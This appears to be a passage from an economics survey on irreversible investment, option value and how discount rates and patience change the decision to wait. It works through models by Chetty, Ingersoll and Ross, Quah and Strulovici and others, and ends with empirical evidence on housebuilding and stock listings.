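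Pindyck points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, with opposite implications for when to act. Irreversible damage, such as a polluted lake, is a reason to act early. But the money spent on preventing it can't be recovered either, which is a reason to wait until the danger is clearer.

To compare the two, Fisher and Hanemann calculate what future information would be worth if the authority controlled pollution now, and what it would be worth if it did not. The difference is the correction a planner should add to an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. It is positive, and favours control, when controlling pollution leaves the authority more able to act on the information. It can be negative, for instance when a treatment plant is expensive and the lake would recover anyway.

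A lower discount rate can strengthen both the case for waiting and the case for acting early. Suppose a pollution law would commit a region to spending 30 a year forever, and there is an even chance that research will show within a year that the pollution is harmless. If it is harmful, a year's delay will leave permanent damage worth 20 a year. Apart from the first year's spending, delay saves an average of 15 a year and causes average damage of 10 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the saving is worth 150 and the damage 100. At 2%, both are five times as large, at 750 and 500. In this example waiting is better at either rate, but if the damage were 40 a year, acting early would be better at either rate, and by more at 2%.

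The balance changes if the region pays the whole cost at the start. Suppose the law costs 1,000 once, and a year's delay still risks damage of 20 a year. Delay gives an even chance of avoiding the cost and postpones it otherwise. This saves about 545 at a discount rate of 10% and 510 at 2%, so the saving hardly depends on the rate. The present value of the average damage rises from 100 at 10% to 500 at 2%. At 1% it reaches 1,000, well above the saving from delay. An authority with a very low discount rate should therefore act now, and one with a higher rate should wait.

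### The factory at other discount rates

The next table repeats the calculation for Dixit and Pindyck's factory at discount rates other than 10%. The factory still costs 1,600 and, from next year, will earn either 300 or 100 a year with equal probability.

| Discount rate | Building now | Waiting a year, then deciding | Quasi-option value | Waiting premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,600 | 2,476 | 0 | 0 |
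| 7% | 1,457 | 1,395 | 33 | 0 |
| 8% | 1,100 | 1,134 | 116 | 34 |
| 10% | 600 | 773 | 227 | 173 |
| 12% | 267 | 536 | 298 | 269 |
| 14.3% | 0 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| 20% | −400 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| 25% | −600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting beats both building now and never building only when the discount rate is between about 7.6% and 23.1%. The premium peaks at 350 when the rate is one-seventh (about 14.3%). The corresponding discount factors are about 0.93 and 0.81 at the limits and 0.875 at the peak.

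The premium is hump-shaped because the best alternative to waiting changes at a discount rate of 14.3%. Above that rate, building now loses money on average, so the best alternative is never to build. The premium is then the value of the right to build if the price turns out to be high. A lower discount rate makes that right more valuable, consistent with the common claim.

Below 14.3%, the alternative to waiting is to build now. A factory built today will earn 200 a year on average, while waiting earns only 150 because the firm produces nothing if the price is low. That difference of 50 a year is worth 250 today at a discount rate of 20% but 1,000 at 5%. As the rate falls, a factory facing the low price loses less money, and below about 6.7% it is profitable. No news could then change the firm's decision, so the quasi-option value is zero. Between 6.7% and 7.6%, the information is worth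 something, but less than the firm loses by postponing its income.

The valley example behaved differently because its second-period values were fixed. The factory's income continues forever, so the loss a firm can avoid by waiting also depends on the discount rate.

A low discount rate removes the reason to wait when the worst outcome is a small but lasting gain, as it is with the low price of 100, but strengthens it when a mistake causes lasting harm. If the low price were 0, the factory would never pay for itself in the bad case, however low the rate, and the premium would fall only from 673 at a rate of 10% to about 600 as the rate approached zero. If the bad outcome were a permanent cost of 100 a year, perhaps for containing a leak, the premium would rise from 773 at 10% to 3,116 at 2%, and would keep growing as the rate fell further.

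### Firms that learn by waiting

*Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment* (Chetty 2004), the working paper behind Chetty's 2007 article, considers many firms that can learn by waiting and shows that a lower interest rate can reduce their current investment. Economists usually expect a lower rate to increase investment, because it makes more projects profitable.

In his basic model, a firm can build a plant for a fixed cost. Demand for its product is either good, in which case the plant is profitable, or bad, in which case it loses money at any interest rate. Each firm starts with its own belief about the probability that demand is good. A firm that waits one period sees some evidence about demand, updates its belief and then decides whether to build. Waiting delays the plant's revenue without reducing it, as it might for a drug company whose patent keeps rivals away, so the only cost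 of waiting is interest.

In Chetty's model, a firm should invest now only if its expected profit is positive and would grow at less than the interest rate if the firm waited. Expected profit grows with delay because the firm can avoid some bad investments. Chetty compares this to the old problem of when to cut down a tree, which the owner should leave standing as long as it grows faster than money in the bank.

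His illustrations use a cost of 100 and revenue, one period after investment, of 140 if demand is good and 80 if it is bad. Suppose for simplicity that waiting one period reveals which it is. At an interest rate of 2%, a firm that is 95% sure of good demand expects a profit of 34.3 from investing now. If it waits, it expects 35.4 next period. This is an increase of 3.1%, which is more than the interest rate, so the firm waits. At an interest rate of 5%, waiting increases expected profit by only 3.9%, so the firm invests now. At 30%, investing now has an expected profit of only 5.4, and waiting would increase it by 36%, so the firm waits again. It invests immediately only if the interest rate is between about 3.5% and 28.5%.

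The curve for all firms follows from comparing the two plans. Write λ for the firm's belief that demand is good and γ for its discount factor. Then

invest now: γ(80 + 60λ) − 100

wait and learn: γλ(140γ − 100)

Setting these equal gives the lowest belief at which a firm invests now:

λ* = (100 − 80γ)/(160γ − 140γ²)

If firms' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the results are as follows.

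| Interest rate | Belief needed to invest now | Share of firms investing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 13% | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| 25% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 35% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |

Current investment rises with the interest rate up to about 13% and then falls, a pattern economists call backward-bending. At a zero interest rate nobody invests, because firms lose nothing by waiting for information. As the rate rises, the most confident firms stop waiting first, because they have the least to learn. At high rates, the usual effect of interest rates dominates, and investment falls because fewer projects are profitable. Chetty proves that the curve has this shape in his basic model for any payoffs, distribution of beliefs or quality of evidence.

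Nobody observes investment falling to zero when interest rates reach zero. Chetty replies that some investment, such as replacing worn-out machines, involves almost no learning, and that waiting usually has costs other than interest. Adding these to the model makes investment positive at a zero rate. Investment can still rise with the interest rate when rates are low, as long as the other costs of waiting are small compared with what firms gain by waiting.

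When the interest rate is close to zero, firms in Chetty's model wait, while the builder in Dixit and Pindyck's factory example invests at once. This is because a bad plant in Chetty's model still loses 20 at such a low rate, and a delayed plant still earns its full revenue. In the factory example, the low rate makes even the bad case profitable, and each year of delay permanently loses a year of income.

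In this version of Chetty's model, a firm that is 90% sure of good demand never invests immediately. Its waiting premium falls from 2.0 at a zero interest rate to 0.4 at 13%, rises to 3.0 at 34%, and disappears at 40%. The hump in the factory example's waiting premium is therefore not a general property of waiting for information.

#### Scale and competition

In the basic model each firm either builds one plant or does nothing. Chetty next lets firms choose how much to invest. The curve remains backward-bending, because a firm still has no reason to invest before it learns if the interest rate is zero, and no reason to invest at all if the rate is very high. He points out that one large firm with many possible projects, some more promising than others, faces the same decisions as many small firms with one project each.

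Competition makes waiting riskier, because rivals may take the profits in the meantime. In Chetty's competitive version, the price falls as more firms enter, and each product earns a profit for only one period before others copy it. Even at a zero interest rate, the most confident firms now invest immediately to get the high early price. Investment still rises with the interest rate near zero under a condition that compares two firms. One is only just willing to invest in the first period, and the other only just breaks even in the second. The first firm's belief that its product is good, multiplied by the chance that it would go ahead later if the product were good, must be greater than the second firm's belief that its own product is good.

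The condition ensures that the option to wait still has value. If the first firm is 90% confident and would go ahead with a good product 80% of the time, multiplying the two gives 0.72. The condition then holds if firms with a 50% chance of success break even in the second period. It fails if the evidence is perfect and enough firms enter, because everyone who invests later then knows that their product is good, and competition drives the price down to cost. A firm that waited then earns no profit, and a higher interest rate reduces investment. Chetty shows that the condition holds when success and failure are far enough apart. His result therefore holds under competition in risky industries where firms keep an advantage for a while, but not in general.

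Other choices can strengthen the effect. For example, a builder may choose between a fast method that uses expensive materials and a slow one that needs less investment. At a zero interest rate everyone chooses the slow method, so a lower rate can reduce current spending even when waiting brings no information.

Chetty also predicts that a rise in interest rates is most likely to increase investment where firms have most to learn, such as among high-technology start-ups, provided that bad projects lose enough. If the evidence is worthless, higher rates always reduce investment. The positive effect weakens over longer periods, because firms learn less from each further round of evidence and many of those that waited eventually invest. These results apply when the change in interest rates comes from outside, such as from a central bank's decision, but not when rates rise because firms want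 to invest more.

In Chetty's basic model, a fall in interest rates can reduce investment, but it always raises the value of a firm, since both investing now and waiting become more valuable. He describes low interest rates as encouraging firms to invest in information instead of buildings and machines.

### Uncertain interest rates

In all the models so far, investors know the discount rate and are uncertain about something else. *Waiting to Invest* (Ingersoll and Ross, 1992) showed that even a project with certain payments has an option value if future interest rates are uncertain. An investor who delays may be able to discount the same payments at a lower rate, so the choice for almost every project is between investing now and investing later.

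In a simple example, a machine costs 1,200 and is certain to pay 100 a year forever, starting one year after purchase. The interest rate is 10% this year, and from next year it will be either 5% or 15% forever, with equal probability. Next year the remaining payments will be worth 2,000 at the low rate or 667 at the high rate, an average of 1,333. Buying the machine now is therefore worth (100 + 1,333)/1.1 − 1,200, or about 103. If the investor waits and buys only if the rate falls, the investor has an even chance of gaining 800 next year, which is worth 364 today. The waiting premium is the difference between these two values, 261.

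In Ingersoll and Ross's model, the interest rate moves randomly at every moment, with no tendency to rise or fall. Dias and Shackleton (2005), in *Investment Hysteresis Under Stochastic Interest Rates*, apply the same process to a project that costs 10 and pays 1 a year forever. The ordinary rule is to invest when the interest rate is below 10%. Using a volatility from an earlier study of actual interest rates, they find that the investor should wait until the rate falls to 1.94%. With about a third of that volatility, the threshold is 8.09%. If the investor can recover half the cost later, the 1.94% threshold rises only to 1.99%, because an investor who buys at such a low rate is unlikely to want to sell for a long time.

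The 1.94% figure probably overstates the effect. Dias and Shackleton acknowledge that actual interest rates seem to return toward a long-run average, whereas in this model they can drift down to zero and stay there. An investor who expects rates to recover has less reason to wait for an extremely low rate.

Ingersoll and Ross conclude that investment need not rise when interest rates fall. A lower rate makes a project more valuable if started today, but it can also make the project more valuable if postponed. They also conclude that total investment depends on both the level and the uncertainty of interest rates.

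#### Short and long projects

Interest rates affect distant payments more than near ones, so the length of a project should matter. Ingersoll and Ross examined this with a project that makes a single payment after a given number of years. In *Cashflow Immediacy and the Value of Investment Timing*, Boyle and Guthrie object that lengthening the time to payment also makes the project less valuable if started today, so the comparison mixes the effect of timing with the effect of lower project value. They instead compare projects that are equally valuable today but pay out at different times.

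Boyle and Guthrie split the value of waiting into the value of a firm commitment to invest at a later date and the value of being able to cancel that commitment if interest rates rise too far. For the machine, these are 121 and 242, for a total of 364 (the parts are rounded). Both are larger for projects with later payments, as long as all interest rates move in the same direction and investors do not expect them to rise.

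Suppose the machine instead makes a single payment of 1,433 one year after purchase. Buying it now is still worth 103. But next year it will be worth buying at either interest rate, and the right to wait is worth only 96, so the investor should buy now. Postponing the purchase is worthwhile only for the everlasting machine, even though both machines have the same value today and the uncertainty about interest rates is the same.

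This result can reverse if short-term and long-term interest rates move in opposite directions. It can also reverse if investors expect rates to rise steeply, since that reduces the value of distant payments most. Boyle and Guthrie suspect that an expected rise changes the ranking only when investors should start both projects immediately anyway, and they find that this is true for an option that never expires.

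#### Rates that investors expect to rise or fall

*Irreversible Investment Under Interest Rate Variability* (Alvarez and Koskela, 2002) separates expected changes in interest rates from unexpected ones. It first considers a rate that moves along a known path toward a long-run level of 3%. In its example, a project costs 1 and is worth 0.1 today, and its value grows by 1% a year.

If the interest rate is 5% and stays there, the investor should wait 92 years and accept a profit of 0.25. If it gradually falls to 3%, at the fastest pace in the example, the investor should wait 110 years for a profit of 0.50. At a current rate of 1.5%, the investor should wait 179 years if the rate stays there but only 110 if it rises to 3%. An investor who assumes that today's rate will last therefore invests too early when rates will fall and too late when they will rise.

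Random changes in the discount rate around its expected path always encourage waiting in their model, and larger changes encourage it more. This is because an uncertain rate gives distant payoffs more weight, on average, than a known rate equal to its average would. If the rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a payment of 100 in 100 years has an average present value of about 19. If the rate were known to be 3%, the payment would be worth only about 5. Uncertainty about the discount rate therefore works somewhat like a lower discount rate for distant payoffs. Uncertainty about the project's own value adds to the incentive to wait.

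Alvarez and Koskela assume that the project's value follows the same path regardless of interest rates. For a machine with fixed payments, a fall in rates also raises the machine's value. A temporarily high rate is still a reason to wait, because a year's delay saves interest on the cost at this year's rate and loses only this year's income. Suppose a machine costs 1,200 and pays 100 a year. If the rate is 10% this year and certain to be 5% from next year on, buying now is worth 709 and waiting a year is worth 727. If the rate is already 5%, buying now is worth 800 and waiting is worth 762.

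## General theorems on patience and stopping

The solved models give different answers on whether more patient agents wait longer, and each assumes a particular kind of uncertainty. In *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (2013), Quah and Strulovici prove that in a broad class of stopping problems, a more patient agent never stops earlier than a less patient one, whatever form the uncertainty takes. This class excludes problems where stopping means paying for a stream of income, which explains much of why the solved models differ.

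### Ranking agents by patience

A discount function gives the weight that an agent puts on a payoff at each future date. Quah and Strulovici call agent B more patient than agent A if the ratio of B's weight to A's never falls as the date gets later. When both agents have constant discount rates, the one with the lower rate is more patient. With rates of 5% and 10%, for example, the ratio is 1 today, 1.05 after one year and 1.59 after ten. If the rates vary over time, B is more patient as long as B's rate is never above A's.

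In behavioural terms, B is more patient than A exactly when, in every choice between a prize at one date and a different prize at a later date, B waits whenever A does. If the ratio of weights fell between two dates, some pair of prizes would lead A to wait and B to take the earlier prize.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Comparative Patience*, compares patience differently, by the share of a payment stream's value that an agent loses when part of the stream is delayed. Suppose two agents will each receive 100 today and 100 in ten years, and the second payment is delayed by a year. An agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 loses 2.6% of the stream's value. An agent with a factor of 0.5 loses only 0.05%, because it already places little value on the second payment. Whitmeyer's stricter definition cannot rank two agents with different constant discount rates and an infinite horizon. The ratio of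 weights is still the right test for decisions about when to stop, because a choice between two dated prizes is itself a stopping problem.

### When patience means stopping later

In a pure stopping problem, an agent chooses only when to stop. It receives income or bears costs until then, and takes a final payoff when it stops. Quah and Strulovici assume that the final payoff is never negative, that the agent may stop at any date, and that its discount function is not random. The income, costs and final payoff can be random, and the agent can learn about them over time. Under these conditions, a more patient agent facing the same payoffs values the problem at least as highly and, with probability one, stops at the same time or later.

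Suppose an agent can take a one-off prize of 100 now, or wait a year for an equal chance of 240 or nothing. The average payoff from waiting is 120, so waiting is better at any discount rate below 20%. The waiting premium is 9 at a rate of 10%, 14 at 5% and 19 at 1%. As in the valley example, the premium rises with patience because discounting reduces only the later payoff.

The proof uses the agent's freedom to stop. Suppose the less patient agent follows its best plan. At every date before it stops, the payoffs still to come must have an expected value of at least zero, since otherwise it would stop then. The more patient agent's discount factors equal the less patient agent's multiplied by a ratio that rises over time. Each rise in the ratio puts extra weight on all the payoffs from that date onward, which together are worth at least zero. The same plan is therefore worth at least as much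 to the more patient agent. This holds from any date when the less patient agent continues, so the more patient agent continues too.

The result can reverse when agents are not free to stop. Take a project that pays 100 now and costs 110 next year. An agent that must accept both payments or neither gains about 8 from the project at a discount rate of 20% but loses about 5 at a rate of 5%, so only the less patient agent accepts. If the agents can stop after the first payment, both take the 100 and avoid the cost. When the cost comes first and the income later, a patient agent may accept the cost when an impatient one would not.

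Economists had studied this question earlier for payoffs known in advance. According to Quah and Strulovici, Paul Samuelson showed in 1937 that if the owner can stop a project only on certain dates, a lower discount rate can reduce its value and make it end sooner. In 1969 Kenneth Arrow and David Levhari proved that if the owner can stop at any time and there is no final payoff, a lower rate always raises the project's value and lengthens it. They wanted to know when a project has a single internal rate of return, the discount rate at which its present value is zero. If the value always falls as the rate rises, it can be zero at no more than one rate.

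Amartya Sen pointed out in 1975 that a negative final payoff can also reverse the result. For example, suppose a chore must be done by next year and costs 100 today or 110 next year. At a discount rate of 20%, next year's cost has a present value of 92, so waiting is better. At 5%, its present value is 105, so doing the chore now is better. Sen's example was pollution, which a more patient agent may stop earlier.

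The theorem covers many decisions in which continuing costs money. A person looking for a job or a house, for example, pays for each week of search and ends with something of value. A more patient searcher continues longer, even if the costs change, the searcher learns about the market along the way, or earlier offers remain open.

*Slow persuasion* (2019) gives a related result for research funding. A more patient funder pays for more information and so ends up closer to certainty. Funding climate research can therefore be worthwhile at the low discount rate that Nicholas Stern proposed for climate policy, but not at the higher rate that William Nordhaus favoured. In the model, halving the variance of the noise in the evidence has the same effect on the funder's decision as halving the discount rate.

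Bankruptcy is another case. The owners of an indebted firm receive its income and pay its creditors until they decide to default, after which they get nothing. Suppose the debt costs 100 a year, and the firm's income has no trend and a volatility of 20%. A formula that Quah and Strulovici take from earlier work on corporate debt implies that the owners should default when income falls to 61 at a discount rate of 8%, 50 at 4% and 38 at 2%. More patient owners accept larger losses for the chance that income will recover.

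### Why investment can break the rule

McDonald and Siegel's investor, who chooses when to pay a fixed cost I for a project worth V, faces a problem much like the one-off prize. Nobody would invest when V − I is negative, so the investor can treat a negative payoff as zero. If the discount rate doesn't affect how V evolves, the theorem implies that a more patient investor waits longer.

The problem changes when the investor buys a perpetual income P that follows the same path whatever the discount rate. Having the project from date τ onward is like owning its income from today and then giving up everything it earns before τ. The value of owning the income from today does not depend on when the investor acts, so it can be left out of the comparison. The investor therefore chooses τ to maximise

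−(present value of the income lost before τ) − (present value of paying I at τ)

This is a stopping problem in which waiting loses P a year and stopping brings a final payoff of −I. The theorem does not apply because that payoff is negative. Quah and Strulovici use the same rearrangement for an agent who can switch once, for free, from one activity to another. The theorem holds for their problem because a free switch has a final payoff of zero.

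The investment problem can also be written so that the final payoff is zero instead of negative. With continuous compounding, paying I at date τ has the same present value as paying I today and then receiving interest of ρI a year until τ. Waiting therefore earns ρI − P a year, which depends on the discount rate. The theorem compares agents who face the same payoffs, but here a more patient investor saves less by postponing the cost.

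Suppose a project costs 1,000 and is certain to earn 60 a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, each year of delay saves 80 in interest and loses 60 in income, so the investor never builds. At 4%, delay saves only 40, so the more patient investor stops waiting and builds at once.

When income is uncertain, patience has two opposing effects on the decision to wait. A more patient investor is more willing to give up income now for the chance of a better decision later, but also saves less interest by postponing the cost. The second effect is stronger for an everlasting project whose income has a fixed growth rate, so a lower discount rate reduces the required cash flow even though it raises the required project value. The first effect is stronger for a one-year project because it is almost a one-off prize.

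The theorem also does not cover a change in the market interest rate that alters the project's growth. Under Pindyck's fixed payout rate, a lower interest rate changes the project's growth as well as the discount rate, so the fall in the required multiple does not contradict the theorem.

### Agents that influence what happens next

Many agents can also affect their future payoffs while they wait. For example, a firm can repair its machines or change its product before deciding whether to close. Quah and Strulovici show that a more patient agent values such a problem at least as highly as a less patient one does, provided the final payoff is not negative. If future payoffs depend only on the present state and the agent's later choices, the more patient agent is also willing to continue in every state in which the less patient one would. But it may still stop earlier, because its choices may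 lead it sooner to a state in which both would stop.

In one example, an agent moves along a track from 0 at a speed of either 1 or 2. On the first unit of track, moving slowly earns 1 per unit of time and moving fast costs 0.01. Between 1 and 10 the agent earns a large amount per unit of time at either speed, and beyond 10 it loses the same amount. Every agent therefore moves slowly from 1 to 10 and stops at 10. A patient agent moves fast through the first unit to reach the large payoffs sooner, so it stops after 9.5 units of time. A very impatient agent prefers the small immediate income and moves slowly for at least part of the first unit, so it stops later.

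Quah and Strulovici show that a more patient agent still stops later when the problem has a single continuously changing state, such as a firm's capital, a higher state always means a higher payoff, and stopping brings no reward. This is because a more patient agent gains more from raising the state and so pushes it higher. The same reasoning implies that a more patient society accumulates more capital at every date, even without the usual assumption of diminishing returns. If stopping brings a large reward, however, a patient agent may work to earn it and leave, while an impatient one stays where it is. Artificial agents in a Markov decision process usually control their path as well as when to stop, so the pure stopping theorem alone is not enough to predict how long they will continue.

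Random discounting can also reverse the result. Quah and Strulovici describe a project that costs 1 now and 2 next period, then pays 21 or loses 4 with equal probability. Agent A, whose discount factor is always one-half, values it at 0.125 and invests. Agent B discounts the same way, except that B gives the final payoff a weight of one-half instead of one-quarter if it is the loss. B is at least as patient as A in both cases, but values the project at −0.375 and refuses it, because the extra patience only increases the weight of the loss. Roughly speaking, this reversal cannot happen if the more patient agent's discount rate tends to be low when payoffs are high.

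### Investors whose patience changes

People with decreasing impatience, who discount near delays more heavily than distant ones, may not carry out their plans. An investor might intend to wait for a high price but then sell early. Economists call such an investor naive if they do not foresee this and sophisticated if they do.

Quah and Strulovici compare two such investors by checking whether one is more patient than the other at every date. For the usual models of decreasing impatience, they prove that the more patient investor stops later, even when both are sophisticated. The paper's introduction has "earlier" instead of "later", but the theorem and its proof clearly establish "later". Quah and Strulovici also show that a naive investor stops no earlier than a sophisticated one with the same preferences, because the naive investor expects to make better use of the time gained by waiting.

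The result can fail if the investor will become more patient. Suppose an investor can take 1 now, must then bear a loss of 10 to continue, and would afterwards receive slightly more than 10 in total, spread over a very long time. An investor whose discount factor is always one-half takes the 1 and then stops. Another investor has the same preferences today but will not discount at all from next period on. That future self would accept the loss of 10 to get the later income, which today's self considers worth far less than the loss. Today's self therefore stops immediately, giving up the 1, to prevent the future self from continuing.

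Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, add present bias to the standard investment model. Their entrepreneur discounts at a constant rate ρ, but also multiplies every payoff that arrives after a random date by a factor δ below 1. At that date a "future self" takes over, with the same bias towards its own present. If the payoff is a lump sum, a sophisticated entrepreneur should invest when the project's value reaches

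b/(b−1) × I, where b = δβ₁ + (1−δ)β₂

Here β₁ and β₂ are the standard model's β at discount rates of ρ and ρ + λ, where λ is the yearly chance that a future self takes over.

Suppose ρ is 4%, λ is 4% and δ is 0.7, with no growth and a volatility of 20%. The present self then lasts 25 years on average, about as long as one generation might run a family firm. If the project pays a lump sum, present bias lowers the value required for investment from 2.00 to 1.86 times the cost, so investment happens sooner. If the project pays a perpetual income instead, present bias delays investment, because the required income under Grenadier and Wang's formula rises from 8.0% to 9.3% of the cost.

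When the payoff is a lump sum, an entrepreneur with present bias hurries to collect it before a future self takes over. When the payoff is a perpetual income, much of the money arrives after that date anyway, so the bias also makes the project less valuable. If the income lasts for a limited time, the two effects cancel at a certain duration. Grenadier and Wang apply this to property developers. Present bias may lead developers who sell a building as soon as they finish it to build too early, which could contribute to a glut of offices. It makes developers who keep the building and collect rent more cautious.

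Naive entrepreneurs wait longer than sophisticated ones in both cases. For a lump sum, this brings their waiting time closer to that of an entrepreneur with no present bias, so failing to foresee their own behaviour partly offsets the bias.

#### Groups with different discount rates

A similar formula applies to groups. Wei (2016), in *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications*, studies a group that averages its members' discount functions. One averages the members' βs to find the value at which the group should invest for a lump sum. Grenadier and Wang's entrepreneur therefore invests at the same point as a committee that gives 70% weight to a member with a 4% discount rate and 30% to one with an 8% rate.

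A group whose members have different discount rates has decreasing impatience, even if each member's rate is constant. Payoffs in the distant future are worth almost nothing to members with high rates, so members with low rates largely determine the group's valuation of them. *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* similarly concludes that such a group should not use a constant rate, even if every member does.

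Wei shows that when an investment pays a lump sum, groups invest later if they are more patient or if their members' discount rates vary more. Suppose half the members discount at 2% and half at 12%, and the project's value has no expected growth and a volatility of 20%. Alone, the 2% members would invest when the project's value reached 2.62 times its cost, and the 12% members at 1.50 times. Together they invest at 1.76 times, compared with 1.70 for a group whose members all use the average rate of 7%. In *Discounting, Diversity, and Investment*, Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2018) extend this conclusion to a single investor who is unsure which rate to use, and find that stronger decreasing impatience also delays investment.

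This seems to contradict Grenadier and Wang, who find that present bias speeds up investment when the payoff is a lump sum, but the two comparisons hold different rates fixed. Grenadier and Wang keep the long-run discount rate at ρ and add extra impatience about the near future, which makes the investor less patient overall. Wei's example keeps the group's initial rate at 7% and lowers its rate for later dates, which makes the group more patient. The entrepreneur in the earlier example, whose initial rate is 5.2%, invests at 1.86 times the cost. This threshold lies between the 1.84 required at a constant 5.2% and the 2.00 required at a constant 4%.

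For a perpetual income the order is reversed. An entrepreneur with a constant discount rate of 5.2% requires an income of 9.6% of the cost, the present-biased entrepreneur requires 9.3%, and one with a constant rate of 4% requires 8.0%. The reversal also helps to explain why *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting* finds that decreasing impatience leads a firm to expand earlier. The new capacity in that model produces a continuing income, and the discount rate for the immediate future stays fixed as impatience declines faster. The paper instead argues that decreasing impatience encourages risk-taking in both models, because investing for a lump sum ends the investor's exposure to an uncertain future, whereas adding capacity increases it.

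### Comparing growth with the discount rate

In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) apply a rule to economics, biology, psychology and machine learning: one should wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and act when the two become equal. The one-off prize fits the rule, since its average value grows by 20% in a year. A reward that starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year has a growth rate of 1/t after t years, so the best time to collect it is after 20 years at a discount rate of 5% and after 50 years at 2%. In biology, the rule implies that an animal should delay breeding while its fertility grows with age at a rate higher than the sum of its death rate and the population's growth rate.

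An agent should postpone a loss while it grows more slowly than the discount rate, which is the opposite of the rule for gains. If a chore brings a loss of 100 when done now or 110 when done next year, the loss grows by 10%. Agents with a discount rate above 10% put the chore off, and more patient agents do it now.

The rule depends only on the difference between the two rates, so slower growth in the reward has the same effect on behaviour as a higher discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt therefore argue that researchers who infer people's impatience from their choices may be measuring their expectations about the reward instead. Discounting can also represent a risk of losing the reward. In machine learning, one interpretation of the discount factor γ is the chance that the process continues for another step. Similarly, the risk of a collapse adds to the discount rate in McDonald and Siegel's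 model.

When the reward is uncertain and the agent can refuse it, the reward used in the rule must include the value of being able to refuse the project if V falls. In McDonald and Siegel's model with no growth, the average of V − I stays constant, so applying the rule to that average would mean investing as soon as V exceeded the cost, I. But at a discount rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the model's investment threshold is twice the cost.

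Volatility also has the opposite effect in one of Tannira and Bettencourt's examples. A risk-averse agent collects a randomly growing resource at no cost, so it gains nothing from the option to refuse. More volatility only makes the future reward less attractive, so the agent waits less.

#### Exploring when the agent can go back

Tannira and Bettencourt also apply the rule to exploration. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose payoffs it may not know. Suppose a safe machine always pays F, a known amount between 0 and 1. A risky machine pays 1 on every play if it is good and 0 if it is bad, so one play shows which it is. The agent believes the risky machine is good with probability ψ, which is less than F.

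One play of the risky machine costs F − ψ on average. With probability ψ it reveals a good machine, which pays an extra 1 − F on every later play. This benefit has a present value of ψ(1 − F) × γ/(1 − γ). Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives the highest safe payoff at which the agent should still try the risky machine:

ψ/(1 − γ + γψ)

This threshold is a Gittins index, which measures how attractive an uncertain option is once the value of learning about it is included.

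| Discount factor per play | Highest safe payoff worth risking if ψ is 10% | Highest safe payoff worth risking if ψ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 for one play of a machine that has a 1% chance of being good. As the discount factor approaches 1, the agent becomes willing to try any machine that might be better than the safe one.

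Quah and Strulovici prove a more general version, in which the agent has several risky machines and learns about each one gradually. A more patient agent experiments longer on every risky machine if playing one reveals nothing about the others. If the agent can also choose how fast to experiment, a more patient agent may work faster and finish sooner.

Patience favours trying something new in the bandit problem, whereas it favours waiting for McDonald and Siegel's investor. The bandit agent learns by acting, and it can return to the safe machine after one bad play. If it could never go back, it should try the risky machine only if that machine's average payoff per play, ψ, were greater than the safe machine's certain payoff, F, whatever the discount factor.

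## Evidence from firms, markets and laboratory players

Researchers cannot observe a firm's waiting premium directly, so they compare the dates when firms act with interest rates, prices and volatility. Most studies test whether firms wait longer when the future is less certain. Only a few observe changes in interest rates, and in every case other things changed at the same time. Experimenters can change one variable and hold the rest fixed, but their players wait for minutes rather than years.

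### Interest rates and the date of investment

*Residential Investment and Interest Rates* (Capozza and Li, 2001) tested whether higher interest rates sometimes increase housebuilding, although economists usually expect them to reduce it. In the paper's model, a landowner chooses both when to build and how intensively to use the land. A lower interest rate makes a large building more valuable, so the owner may wait until rents justify one instead of putting up a small one now. If a project lasts forever and its size and growth rate are fixed, a higher discount rate always raises the income needed for investment. When the owner can choose the size, a higher rate can bring building forward if growth or uncertainty is high.

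Capozza and Li studied residential investment and found that 25–50% of their sample lay in the range where investment rises with interest rates. According to Chetty, they estimated how building permits responded to interest rates in each US metropolitan area between 1981 and 1989. The response was most negative where house prices were steadiest and most positive in the riskiest areas. This fits Chetty's prediction that higher rates are most likely to encourage investment where firms have the most to learn by waiting.

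However, interest rates often rise when incomes and housing demand are also rising. If demand surged in a city as rates went up, construction there would seem to respond positively to rates, whatever developers thought about waiting. Comparing cities does not remove this problem, because demand may fluctuate most in the cities where prices are riskiest.

Stock-market listings provide a much longer record. In *Interest Rates and Initial Public Offerings*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004) treat a firm's first sale of shares to the public as an irreversible investment, because the firm uses the money to commit to a product and a technology. In their model, the firm can keep improving its idea before it lists, but it earns nothing during that time and pays a fixed cost when it lists.

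In one of their examples, the firm's potential output grows with the square root of its age. Suppose listing costs 30 times the firm's potential yearly output at age one. Their formula implies that the firm should wait 28 years at an interest rate of 2%, 15 years at 7% and 26 years at 15%. As in Chetty's model, the firm loses little by waiting when the rate is low, while a very high rate makes it hard to cover the fixed cost.

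Jovanovic and Rousseau measured how old US firms were when they joined a stock exchange between 1886 and 2002. They found founding dates for 4,221 firms and incorporation dates for 6,632. They averaged the waits before listing by decade and compared them with the average real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) on short-term company debt. In decades when the real rate was one percentage point higher, the average wait from founding to listing was about three and a half years shorter. A fitted curve gives a wait of 39 years at a real rate of zero, 27 years at 4.4% and 31 years at 7%.

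The downward part of the curve is statistically significant, but the upward part is not. The study therefore supports the prediction that firms wait longer when interest rates are low, but it provides little evidence about high rates. It also has only 12 observations, one per decade, and several have negative real rates, which the model does not allow for.

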